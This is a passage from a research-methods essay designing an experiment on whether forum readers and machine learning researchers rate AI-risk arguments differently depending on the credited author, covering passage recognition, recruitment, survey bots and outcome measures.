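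The sample passage about chimpanzees is 108 words long, which might be enough to identify the author if a famous writer had written it. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words of an unpublished column to Claude Opus 4.7, which correctly named her as the author. Two rival models named other writers. Claude couldn't identify friends of hers who had published little, but it often guessed other members of their social circle. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* reports similar results for a Finnish AI safety researcher. The model recognized the researcher in some texts, but in others it seemed to mistake them for other Finnish writers.

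These near misses could cause trouble even if every passage were new. If an unknown writer had picked up the forums' style, a model might attribute the passage to Yudkowsky. That wrong answer would then lead a reader who had seen the passage under LeCun's name to doubt that LeCun wrote it.

Some models refuse to guess who wrote a text. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a LessWrong post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused much more often than 4.7 and never identified the post's author, whom 4.7 had sometimes named. Desai and colleagues found that refusals also depend on how people access the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used a coding app, but for 14 when they queried it directly.

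AI agents that can search the web are another risk. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used such agents to identify 67% of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News, and 90% of the agents' identifications were correct. The agents worked from summaries of everything a user had posted, so this result is weak evidence about short passages. But an ordinary web search would be enough to find a passage that was already published.

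None of this research measures how many participants would ask a model who wrote a passage. The researcher could ask participants at the start not to look anything up, then ask at the end whether they did. It would also help to give each passage to several models several times before the study, and rewrite any passage they keep attributing to the same person.

### How recognition changes the result

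Suppose that readers who recognize a passage ignore its credit completely. The experiment would then find

measured effect = (1 − share who recognize it) × effect on everyone else

Suppose attribution doesn't affect readers who recognize the argument, and its effect on everyone else is 0.22 standard deviations, the size found among economists. Then 10% recognition reduces the measured effect to 0.90 × 0.22 ≈ 0.20, which hardly matters. With 40% recognition, the measured effect is 0.60 × 0.22 ≈ 0.13, and the study would need almost three times as many readers to detect it as reliably as it would with no recognition.

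Recognition could also distort the comparison between the two groups. If 40% of forum readers and 10% of machine learning researchers recognized the passages, the forum readers would show an effect of 0.13 and the researchers 0.20, even if names had the same influence on everyone who didn't recognize the passages. Forum readers would then seem less deferential only because more of them already knew the passages.

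Readers who see through a credit might not ignore it, though. Some would guess what the study was about and give the doomer's passages low ratings to prove that they were not his followers. If 40% of readers reacted this way, with an effect of −0.22, the overall result would be

0.60 × 0.22 + 0.40 × (−0.22) ≈ 0.04

The source effect would almost disappear. If more than half of readers reacted this way, the doomer's name would appear to lower ratings.

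Other readers might mark down any passage whose credit looked false. This would mostly affect passages with mismatched credits, such as an argument for high risk credited to LeCun. The experiment would then overestimate how much readers care whether an argument fits its author's known views.

### Making the passages harder to recognize

The researcher has four main options, and each makes the experiment less like ordinary reading in some way.

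| Option | What readers might still recognize | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Use obscure published passages | The text, through a web search, and the author's style | Few people read them, perhaps because they are weak |
| Have a person rewrite known arguments | The argument, and the absence of the credited author's style | Readers lose the author's voice |
| Have an AI rewrite known arguments | The argument, and signs of AI writing | Readers may trust the prose less |
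| Write new arguments | Very little | These are not the arguments people actually debate |

AI rewriting can hide an author's style fairly well. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, had a model work out who wrote a news article, then used its reasoning to guide a rewrite. The rewrites kept the meaning but made authors harder to identify. Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of several kinds of text. In one set of private peer reviews, the share of authors that two models could name fell from about 41% to 15%.

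The same method had much less effect on research papers, lowering one model's success rate only from 35% to 31%. Another test by Desai and colleagues suggests that this is because the ideas in a paper can reveal a lot about who wrote it, and new wording doesn't change them. They tested Opus 5.5, the successor to Claude Opus 4.8, on 34 recent papers. When it saw only five keywords and had to name two people working on the problem, it named an author of the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, it succeeded 53% of the time. When it saw the full text and had to name the author, it succeeded 76% of the time.

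If an AI rewrites the passages, a reader who checks one credited to LeCun might also learn that an AI wrote it. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the prose as AI-written in 81% of texts where a model had written or polished a person's ideas.

For the example design, it is probably best to have one person edit all 12 passages into the same plain style, and to use well-known arguments that aren't closely associated with any one person. The chimpanzee argument is suitable because many people have made some version of it, but the paperclip maximizer is too closely associated with one person. A note above every passage could say that the text has been edited for length and style, which would help explain why a passage attributed to LeCun doesn't sound like him. The main drawback is that a writer's voice may be part of what readers trust, and the experiment wouldn't measure that.

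Entirely new arguments would be useful in a smaller follow-up. Readers would have no settled opinion about them, so the name attached to an argument might affect their judgments more. But a larger effect on new arguments wouldn't show that recognition had hidden the effect on old ones, because readers also have less information to help them judge a new argument.

### Asking readers what they recognized

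The researcher should ask about recognition only after readers have rated all six passages, because asking sooner would encourage them to look for the real author. Le Goues and colleagues acknowledge that their question may have made reviewers think about authorship when they otherwise wouldn't have.

*Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off in when to ask participants a question. Asking before the experimental text can change how people respond to the text, while asking afterward lets the text change how they answer the question. One solution is to ask a random half of participants before the text and the rest after it. This would work for a general question, such as how much someone has read about AI risk, but not for whether they recognize a particular passage, because they can't report that until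 they have read it.

After the ratings, the experimenters could show each passage again without its credit and ask readers whether they had seen it before, who they thought wrote it while they were rating it, and how sure they were. They could ask separately whether readers associate the argument with anyone. Wrong guesses matter too, because a reader who is certain that Bostrom wrote a passage may ignore its credit even if he didn't write it.

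Even if readers are asked only at the end who wrote the passage, the credited name will influence their answers. Someone who saw Yudkowsky's name may simply repeat it, while someone who saw LeCun's may start to wonder who really wrote the passage. Readers' opinions of the passage may also affect their guesses. One conference in Le Goues and colleagues' study accepted 7% of papers whose authors nobody tried to guess, 22% of papers with a correct guess, and 25% of papers with only wrong guesses. The researchers suggest that reviewers may have been more willing to link good work to people they knew.

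### Why the researcher shouldn't drop recognizers

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but removing everyone who recognized a passage can make them different again if the attribution affected who recognized it. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) examined 75 experimental studies from leading political science journals and found that 35 had dropped participants or adjusted the analysis using something that the treatment could have affected.

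Suppose that names have no effect at all. Out of every 100 forum readers, 40 are veterans who rate a high-risk passage 70, and 60 are newer readers who rate it 50. The average is 58 under any name. Under LeCun's name, 20 of the veterans realize that he didn't write it, and the researcher drops them. The average among the remaining 80 readers is

(20 × 70 + 60 × 50) / 80 = 55

If none of the readers who see the passage under Yudkowsky's name report recognizing it, their average is still 58, and the researcher will find a 3-point source effect that doesn't exist.

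Equal recognition rates don't solve the problem. Suppose 20 newer readers who saw Yudkowsky's name wrongly think they have read the passage before, because it sounds like something he would write. Dropping them raises the average under his name to 60. The researcher has removed 20% of readers from each group and created a false effect of 5 points, almost as large as the 5.5 points the economists' results would suggest.

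*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) describes a similar problem in a repeat of a survey experiment on Americans' attitudes to nuclear weapons. In two of the versions, 6.4% and 7.5% of participants failed a question about what they had just read. Women made up about 25% of those who failed in one version and 64% in the other, so dropping everyone who failed would have changed the two groups in different ways.

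### What to do instead

The main analysis should include everyone. It would then measure the effect of showing a name to these readers, some of whom won't believe it. The researcher could try to correct for the dilution by dividing the result by the share who didn't recognize the passage, so that 0.13 / 0.60 gives back 0.22. But this is right only if the readers who recognized the passage ignored the credit, and the researcher can't confirm this from the data.

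It would be better to measure recognition beforehand. In the earlier test of unnamed passages, 40 people from each group would rate each passage, and they could also guess who wrote it. They would see no names, so the credits couldn't influence their answers. If 4 of the 40 recognized a passage, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to identify a passage that half of readers know, which the researcher could then replace.

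In the main experiment, the researcher could check whether names had less effect on the more familiar passages. That would suggest dilution, though only weakly with 12 passages. The pattern could also arise because famous arguments are better than obscure ones, or because readers have firmer opinions about them.

The researcher could also calculate bounds, the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data. Aronow and colleagues show how to do this for people who would not recognize a passage however it was credited. Suppose 10% of readers recognize it under each of two names. Up to one in nine of the remaining 90% under one name might have recognized it under the other. Nobody can tell which readers these are, so the researcher calculates the average rating twice, once without the highest ninth of ratings and once without the lowest ninth.

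If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, this moves each average by about 5 points in either direction. The difference between the two names could be wrong by almost 11 points, too much to tell whether an effect of 5.5 points is real. If 3% of readers recognize the argument, the possible error falls to about 4 points. Bounds are therefore most useful after the researcher has found passages that few people recognize.

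A further assumption can narrow them. Aronow and colleagues' method extends earlier work that assumed a treatment could push people in only one direction. Here, that would mean LeCun's name might lead some readers to recognize a high-risk passage but would never prevent anyone from recognizing it. If recognition were 5% under Yudkowsky's name and 10% under LeCun's, the researcher would have to trim only the Yudkowsky group, and the possible error would be about 3 points. But Yudkowsky's name might remind some readers where they had seen the argument before, which would make the assumption false.

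## Who should take part, and how can they be reached?

The example design needs 400 forum readers and 400 machine learning researchers. The researchers are easier to find, because their papers list their names and often their email addresses. Nobody has a list of forum readers, and some recent surveys of LessWrong had fewer than 400 respondents.

### Who belongs in each group

The experiment could borrow its definition of machine learning researchers from AI Impacts, which has surveyed the field four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, in 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. With this rule, the experimenters would not have to judge who counts as an expert.

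"Regularly reads" is too vague a criterion for selecting forum readers. In the 2024 LessWrong census, a volunteer-run survey of the site's users, 11% of those who answered the question said they spent no time on the site on an average day. A researcher could require participants to have read at least one post a week for the past six months, on any of the three sites.

Some people will meet both definitions. About 15% of respondents to that census gave AI as their field. About 10% of AI Impacts' 2023 respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Neither figure measures the overlap exactly, but a few dozen people in each sample of 400 could easily belong in the other too.

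Leaving them in would make the groups look more alike than they are. In the first invented example, the source effect was 7 points among forum readers and 2 among researchers. If a tenth of the researchers also read the forums and react as other forum readers do, the researchers' average becomes

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5

and the difference between the groups falls from 5 points to 4.5. That is a small loss, but it is easy to avoid by asking everyone about both their reading and their publications, and limiting the main comparison to people who belong to only one group. The people who belong to both are worth a separate look. They have the same technical training as other researchers, so if they react to names more strongly, a lack of expertise is an unlikely reason.

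### How many people answer

LessWrong's surveys drew 3,083 people in 2016 and 61 in 2020, according to *2022 Survey Results*. The latest census closed in January 2026, but LessWrong's *Surveys* page listed no results for it as of June. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives the size of the 2024 survey of effective altruists, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the most recent survey round for machine learning researchers.

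| Survey | Year | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census | 2022 | 186 |
| LessWrong census | 2023 | 558 |
| LessWrong census | 2024 | 279 |
| Effective Altruism Survey | 2024 | about 1,850 |
| Astral Codex Ten survey | 2025 | 5,975 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | 738 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2,778 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2024 | 1,580 |

The experiment would therefore need 400 forum readers, more than took the 2024 census. The pilot would need another 120 to rate passages without author names, bringing the total to 520, close to the number who took the 2023 census. LessWrong alone probably can't supply that many, so the researcher would have to recruit on the EA Forum as well. Even with both forums, 400 is ambitious for an outside team. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, got about 375 people from two surveys, one of alignment researchers and one of effective altruists.

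The main difficulty in recruiting machine learning researchers is the number of invitations needed. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023 and heard back from 15%, about the same as the rough participation rate among the economists. A similar survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. Recruiting 400 researchers would take about 2,700 invitations at a 15% response rate and 10,000 at 4%. AI Impacts announced its survey in advance, paid people $50 and sent many reminders. The reminders matter a great deal, since only 8% or 9% of people responded before reminders in 2022 and the team usually reaches about 17% after them. At $50 each, 400 researchers would cost $20,000, and forum readers should get the same amount per person.

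### What a difference between the groups would mean

Forum readers differ from machine learning researchers in what they already believe, which names they know, and how much practice they have with this kind of argument. Any of these could make the source effect larger among forum readers, so a larger effect would not by itself show that the forums encourage conformity, though critics will say it does.

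Forum readers' beliefs about AI risk could be very different from those of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar was between 40% and 60% before the event. The median among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the questions were worded slightly differently, and the surveys were more than two years apart, so the comparison only hints at what a self-selected group of forum readers might say.

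A gap that large can make equally trusting readers look very different. Suppose that seeing the doomer's name doubles the odds a reader gives to catastrophe, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A reader who would have said 5% after an unnamed passage has odds of 1 to 19, which double to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. A reader who would have said 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which double to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The first reader moved by 4.5 percentage points and the second by nearly 17, although both treated the name as equally strong evidence. When comparing beliefs between groups, the researcher should therefore measure the change in the logarithm of the odds, which is the same for both readers.

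It would also help to compare people who start from similar beliefs. Machine learning researchers disagree enough among themselves to make this possible. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. At that rate, a sample of 400 would include about 160 such people. The share may have grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The experiment should measure its own participants' beliefs rather than rely on figures from 2023.

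Familiarity with the names could matter even more. A name might raise ratings by 10 points among people who know it and have no effect on anyone else. If 95% of forum readers and 40% of researchers know Yudkowsky, his name would then raise average ratings by 9.5 points among forum readers and 4 points among researchers. The forum readers would look more than twice as deferential, even though people who know the name react identically in both groups.

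The simplest remedy is to ask participants which names they know before they see any passages, then compare only participants who know the same names. Because nobody has seen a credit yet, this avoids the problem caused by dropping people who recognize a passage. The question might reveal the study's purpose, so the researcher could ask it a week earlier in a separate questionnaire. That questionnaire would mix the four authors' names with 20 others, including a few invented ones to catch people who claim to know everybody. Some participants won't return for the second part, but they will have left before the software assigns any credits, so their absence can't bias the comparison between names.

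A second remedy is to compare the groups using names that both know well, probably Bengio and LeCun. In the layout with two names on each side, each reader would see each name once, which gives 400 ratings per name in each group. But this leaves out Yudkowsky, whose influence started the argument. His results would be more useful for comparing forum readers with each other.

Practice is harder to deal with because it could bias the result in either direction. Researchers can check technical steps more easily, while forum readers have seen more arguments about AI risk. If practice makes people rely less on names, forum readers could be more deferential by temperament and still show the same source effect as researchers. Among the economists, experts on a statement's subject reacted to names about as strongly as non-experts, which gives some reason to think practice doesn't matter much.

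Even a comparison that handled all three problems wouldn't show that the forums had made anyone deferential, because people decide for themselves whether to join. In the 2024 census, 22% of respondents had found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning. Many of these people may have admired him before they read a forum post about AI. Comparing newcomers with long-time readers would help a little, and newcomers are the people Garfinkel worried about most. But only about 10% of census respondents had been in the community for a year or less, so the experiment would have about 40 newcomers, too few to learn much from.

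### A third group

A difference between two groups doesn't show which one is unusual. Forum readers could be especially deferential, or machine learning researchers could be especially hard to impress.

Academic philosophers would make a good third group because they judge arguments for a living and most have no stake in LessWrong's reputation. If philosophers and forum readers reacted to names about equally and machine learning researchers reacted less, it would be hard to call the forums unusually deferential. If philosophers reacted more like the researchers, the critics would have a better case that the forums are.

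With philosophers, the difficulty is again which names they know. If only 30% had heard of both Bengio and LeCun, a sample of 400 would contain only 120 usable participants. Geoffrey Hinton might be a better choice than Bengio for an experiment with three groups, because he has a Nobel Prize and, like Bengio, warns that intelligent machines could endanger civilization. A short survey could show which names philosophers recognize before the researcher chooses any. Some philosophers work on AI risk or belong to the effective altruism movement, so philosophers would have to answer the same questions about forum reading as everyone else.

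### An open post or a sampled invitation

The easiest way to recruit forum readers is to publish a post with a link, as the LessWrong census does. The people who respond are not typical readers. In 2024, 27% of census respondents had written a post that the moderators chose for the front page, which the organizer called an obvious selection effect. An open link also makes it impossible to calculate a response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

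Surveys of the same community can give different results when different people volunteer. In *key takeaways from our ea and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio's team and someone citing a larger survey of effective altruists discuss why the two surveys differed on longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority. AE Studio's sample consisted almost entirely of highly engaged members, but the larger survey included even more of them, and their support for longtermist causes was strong. Level of engagement therefore didn't explain the difference, but something else about who volunteered may explain it.

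A better method would be to ask the forums' administrators to send a private message to a random sample of accounts active in the past month. The researcher would then know how many people had received an invitation and could send reminders. This would miss readers without accounts, who made up about 16% of census respondents in 2024 and are probably a larger share of all readers. The Astral Codex Ten survey could reach some of them, since 48% of 2022 LessWrong census respondents had also taken it.

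Sampling also makes the two groups more comparable. If the forum readers were unpaid enthusiasts who responded to a post and the researchers were strangers who were paid $50, the groups would differ in why they took part as well as in what they read. Both groups should get the same message, payment and number of reminders.

The invitation should reveal as little as possible about the topic. AI Impacts described its 2023 survey only as being about "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about extinction would not be more likely to answer. This seems to have worked fairly well. Researchers who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%, so that figure can't be due to enthusiasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the published report of the survey, shows that most groups responded at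 similar rates, though women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate.

Still, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer, and it is hard to learn much about them. In 2024 the team added a link where people could explain why they had declined, and 12 out of tens of thousands did so. Random assignment guarantees a fair comparison among the people who take part, but the source effect measured in that group may not apply to anyone else. In an extreme case where names changed ratings by 5.5 points among the 15% who answered and not at all among the rest, the average for the whole field would be 0.8 points. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change as more people respond. The experiment could do this with a random tenth of its invitations.

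### Participants who talk to each other

Forum readers like to discuss surveys while taking them. In the comments on *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), people report confusing questions and, by tradition, announce that they have finished and get upvotes for it. When one reader objected to a question about the value of a sports car, the organizer explained, behind a spoiler tag, that it was part of a hidden test of whether people's values are consistent. The previous year's census had a similar test, and one respondent suspected what it was while answering.

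An attribution experiment would be much easier to expose. One reader might mention a surprising passage by LeCun, and another might reply that their copy credited it to Yudkowsky. Anyone who read that exchange before taking part would know that some of the credits were false.

Keeping the study short would make the secret easier to keep. In 2022, 172 of the 186 responses to the LessWrong census arrived in the first week, so closing after seven days would have lost only 8%. The researcher could send all the invitations on the same day, give people a private form for complaints, and ask them not to discuss the passages until a stated date. Someone should also watch the forums. If the secret got out, the main analysis could exclude any answers given afterwards, as long as the researcher had committed to that rule in advance.

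Machine learning researchers are less likely than forum readers to discuss the experiment with each other, because there are far more of them and they don't all read the same website. A leak would therefore tend to affect only the forum readers. If those who knew about it ignored the credits, forum readers as a group would look less deferential than they are.

### Answers from machines

Open online surveys also attract automated answers, and the usual defenses no longer work. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person, using models considerably weaker than today's. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch bots and careless participants.

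Automated answers would bias the results as well as add noise, because AI systems react to names too. In Loi's study, GPT-6 Sol's ratings depended heavily on whether a political argument suited its named source. The effect for that model was 30 points on a 100-point scale, calculated in the same way as the 9 points for the chimpanzee passage and its partner. If a tenth of the answers came from a system that behaved this way, they would create an apparent effect of 3 points even if no human cared whether the name fitted the argument.

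Personal invitations are the best protection against strangers who answer repeatedly to collect more payments. The researcher can send single-use links to published authors and to forum accounts created before the study became known. These links can't stop a real participant from having an AI do the task, which is a realistic worry with forum readers because 59% of respondents to the 2024 census already used language models at least once a day. The researcher could ask about AI use at the end and promise to pay participants regardless of their answer, which would at least remove the main reason to lie.

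### Testing the live forum instead

A test on the forum itself would avoid many of these problems, because the participants would be ordinary readers doing what they normally do. After the weeks of anonymous posting suggested in *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, the site could reveal the names and start a second count of votes, giving each post one score without its author's name and one with it. This is better than comparing different posts, but the second group of voters would arrive later and would probably be smaller.

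One reply pointed out that many posts continue a series or a conversation with particular people, so readers need to know the author's earlier work to evaluate them. Hiding the author's name would make such a post harder to understand, and readers could still easily identify the author.

Another approach is an A/B test, in which a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, Turner proposed moving names and votes below each comment's text, and a reader suggested testing the idea this way. A member of the site's team replied that they had spent hundreds of hours on A/B tests and had "basically never learned anything useful from them". They added that most people they knew in product design had the same experience.

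If a site showed the author's name to only some readers, votes from both groups would go into one public total, so readers who couldn't see a famous name would still see the karma it had attracted. The site would have to hide the totals as well, and would then be testing two changes at once. Karma also varies widely from post to post. In 2013 the writer Gwern Branwen followed posts by eight LessWrong authors and randomly gave each post an early upvote or downvote, with a stock comment to justify it. A month later the two sets of posts differed by about 10 karma on average, after an adjustment for one very popular post by Scott Alexander. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

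If karma had a standard deviation of 60 points, reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 16 × (60 / 10)², or 576, posts of each kind. A large forum might publish that many in a few months, but its readers would have to put up with the experiment the whole time.

Using existing data would avoid bothering anyone. Brooks and a colleague collected every EA Forum post and comment from 2024 and 2025, had AI systems grade the reasoning in them, and offered to share the data. A researcher could check whether well-known authors get more karma than other authors whose writing received the same grade. But the grades will miss some of what readers value, and an AI may recognize a famous author even with the name removed.

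The most promising idea in the LessWrong debate came from a reader who was willing to opt in to seeing three random comments on each post with their scores hidden. A member of the site's team objected that three would ruin the sorting, because even very popular posts tend to have only five to ten top-level comments, and the reader suggested one instead. If the site also hid the commenters' names, this would be a small attribution experiment with true names, real comments and readers who had agreed to it. It could show whether people vote differently when they can't see who wrote a comment, although names may have less influence on the people who volunteer than on other readers.

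A live test on the forum couldn't show how readers judge a skeptic's argument under a doomer's name, because all text there appears under its own author's name. The researcher needs a survey for that. A live test would be more useful for studying how names affect what people choose to read, which the survey leaves out. It could also pick up reactions that depend on having an audience. One commenter in the debate looks harder for flaws in high-karma comments because finding one there earns more status, an incentive that is missing from a private questionnaire.

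## What should readers be asked?

Javdani and Chang mainly asked economists how much they agreed with each statement. That suited short opinions with little argument behind them, but the AI passages are arguments, and a reader can accept a conclusion while thinking the case for it is poor. A forum reader who already expects catastrophe might agree with the last sentence of the chimpanzee passage but find the comparison with chimpanzees useless. A machine learning researcher might think the comparison is fair and still put the risk of catastrophe at 2%.

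Readers should rate how far a passage's reasons support its conclusion, separately from whether they agree with it. The first is a narrower question that they can answer mostly from the page, while their answers about agreement would mostly reflect what they already believed. Critics and defenders of the forums could also explain an effect of the source's name on agreement equally well, since a name can be evidence about what the passage leaves out.

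The table compares the main options.

| Measure | What a source effect on it would show | What else affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the conclusion | The name changes what readers believe | Everything they believed beforehand |
| How far the reasons support the conclusion | The name changes how they judge the argument | Steps they can't check |
| How compelling the argument is | The name changes some mixture of belief, judgment and liking | What each reader means by "compelling" |
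| Change in the probability of catastrophe | The name changes how far readers move | The author's own well-known estimate |
| Finding a planted mistake | The name changes how well they check | How hard the mistake is to spot |
| Reading time | The name changes how long they spend | Interest, interruptions and reading speed |
| Willingness to upvote or share | The name changes what they would reward or pass on | What other people will think of them |

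### What happened when AI Impacts polled the public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test of two of these measures on Americans. The test used the same list of arguments that would supply our example passages. About 570 people took part in four small polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

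Every argument got an average rating between 2 and 3, including a control. The poll presented the control as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it contained only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for raising their estimates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that the control might deserve a high rating because it is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music, and the question didn't specify what the argument was supposed to be compelling for.

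Ratings like these do carry some information. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which combines many earlier studies, found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message's effectiveness and their attitudes, so one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. Even this correlation may overstate how informative the ratings are, because people who already support a cause tend to praise any message in its favor.

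The probabilities were also hard to interpret. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, for an average rise of about 1.3%. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that about 25% of people give a different answer when a survey repeats a question, even if nothing important has changed. Much of the movement in the poll could therefore be noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

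The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates went up on average. This is a good reason for the example design's rule that nobody reads both an argument and its reply.

The way people entered their answers also affected the results. They changed their estimates more often with a slider than with a text box or buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. They gave lower first estimates with buttons, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made a low answer seem normal. In the AI experiment, everyone should type a number.

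The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. Participants' estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so many people who deferred completely would have lowered theirs. The result therefore doesn't show that the public fails to defer to experts.

Names could cause the same confusion, because readers associate Yudkowsky with a very high probability and LeCun with one close to zero. Someone who skipped the passage and moved their estimate toward the author's known view would seem to have been persuaded by the argument. An argument against high risk could even raise estimates if it appeared under Yudkowsky's name. The commenter wanted to see how naming particular experts, including Bengio and LeCun, would affect people's estimates. That would be worth knowing, but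 it would measure deference to the experts' conclusions more than any effect on how people judge arguments.

The researcher should ask for an estimate immediately after the first passage, because an estimate given at the end would reflect all six.

### A measure with a right answer

None of these questions can show that a name made anyone's judgment worse. For that, the researcher needs passages with known flaws, such as the comments in Nahar and colleagues' experiment on labels. Participants read a brief introduction to logical fallacies and then rated how "logically accurate" the reasoning was in 32 comments on news stories, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy of one of eight kinds, including the slippery slope and the hasty generalization. Each story had a sound comment and a flawed one, which were shown to different people so that the subject of the story couldn't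 explain the results. Each person saw the same label, or none, throughout.

The most useful result is the gap between the average ratings of sound and flawed comments. A larger gap means readers were better at telling the two apart.

| Label | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.47 |
| AI with human help | 1.29 |
| AI | 1.28 |
| Human with AI help | 0.49 |
| Human | 0.42 |

The human label seems to have made people less likely to notice or penalize bad reasoning. If it had simply made them generous, sound comments should also have been rated higher, but those averaged about 3.8 under every label, which left plenty of room for higher ratings. If all the comments had been flawed, the study couldn't have ruled out generosity.

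Nahar's team also gave the comments to three AI models, and the models' gaps changed much less. GPT-5.2's ranged from 0.65 to 0.80 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 1.17 to 1.34. But people who saw no label had a larger gap than any of the models, so the models weren't better judges. Loi's results for GPT-6 Sol also show that AI systems don't always ignore sources.

The answers are less certain than in arithmetic, because even expert annotators often disagreed about this collection of comments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy and told them that it came from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or told them nothing about its source. The messages moved support for the policies by nearly 10 points out of 100. The labels made no significant difference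 to that shift, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it. This may not conflict with the fallacy study, because Gallegos's team had corrected the factual errors in its messages, and labels made no difference for the sound comments in the fallacy study either.

The AI experiment could include one extra passage after the main six. Half of readers would get a version with a planted mistake and half a sound version, under a credit chosen at random. About 67 forum readers would see the mistake under each credit. If 60% of them caught it, that figure would be accurate to within about 12 percentage points, so the test could detect only a large effect. Adding flawed passages would help, but readers would also learn to hunt for mistakes.

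### Reading time, votes and sharing

Participants in the fallacy experiment took about 25 minutes when the label was "human" or "human with AI help", and about 28 minutes otherwise. With 32 comments to read, the difference was about six seconds per comment. The researchers suggest that people relied more on quick impressions when they thought a human had written the comments.

Reading time alone can't show whether a reader trusts the author, because a reader may also hurry through a passage out of boredom. It is more informative when combined with whether readers catch the planted mistake. Readers who spend less time under a trusted name are being careless, or at least taking a risk, if they miss more mistakes, but efficient if they catch just as many. The survey software can record reading time without adding a question, so there is little reason to leave it out.

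Asking readers to vote would be closer to what happens on the forums, where names clearly could matter. In *Identity effects in social media*, Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) randomly hid or showed commenters' names on a site similar to Reddit. According to MIT Sloan, the experiment ran for 89 weeks and covered nearly 350,000 comments and over 6,400 viewers. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on identity effects in social media*, report that seeing the names accounted for 28% to 61% of the variation in voting associated with commenters' reputation, past output, or habit of returning favors.

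A person who upvotes a comment to return a favor may not have judged it. Many machine learning researchers have also never voted on these forums, so asking about upvotes would be a poor way to compare the two groups.

Answers to a question about sharing are also noisier. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, the label lowered ratings of accuracy by 0.12 points on a six-point scale and willingness to share by 0.10, but only the drop in accuracy ratings was statistically significant. Judging by the margins of error, the sharing question would need about twice as many people to measure an effect as precisely as the accuracy question.

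### Does the first answer anchor the second?

The researcher needs to know what readers believed before reading the argument, but someone who has just typed 10% may stay near 10% to seem consistent. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reported little or no such problem in six studies. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this on 13,163 Americans and found that repeating the question shrank effects by about 20% on average but also roughly halved the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate.

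This is usually a good trade. Suppose the true effect is 5 points and a single question measures it with a standard error of 2. Asking twice would give an average result of 4 with a standard error of 1. The typical total error would then be

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4

which is still less than 2. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found larger effects with repeated questions, apparently because people took the opportunity to revise their views, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

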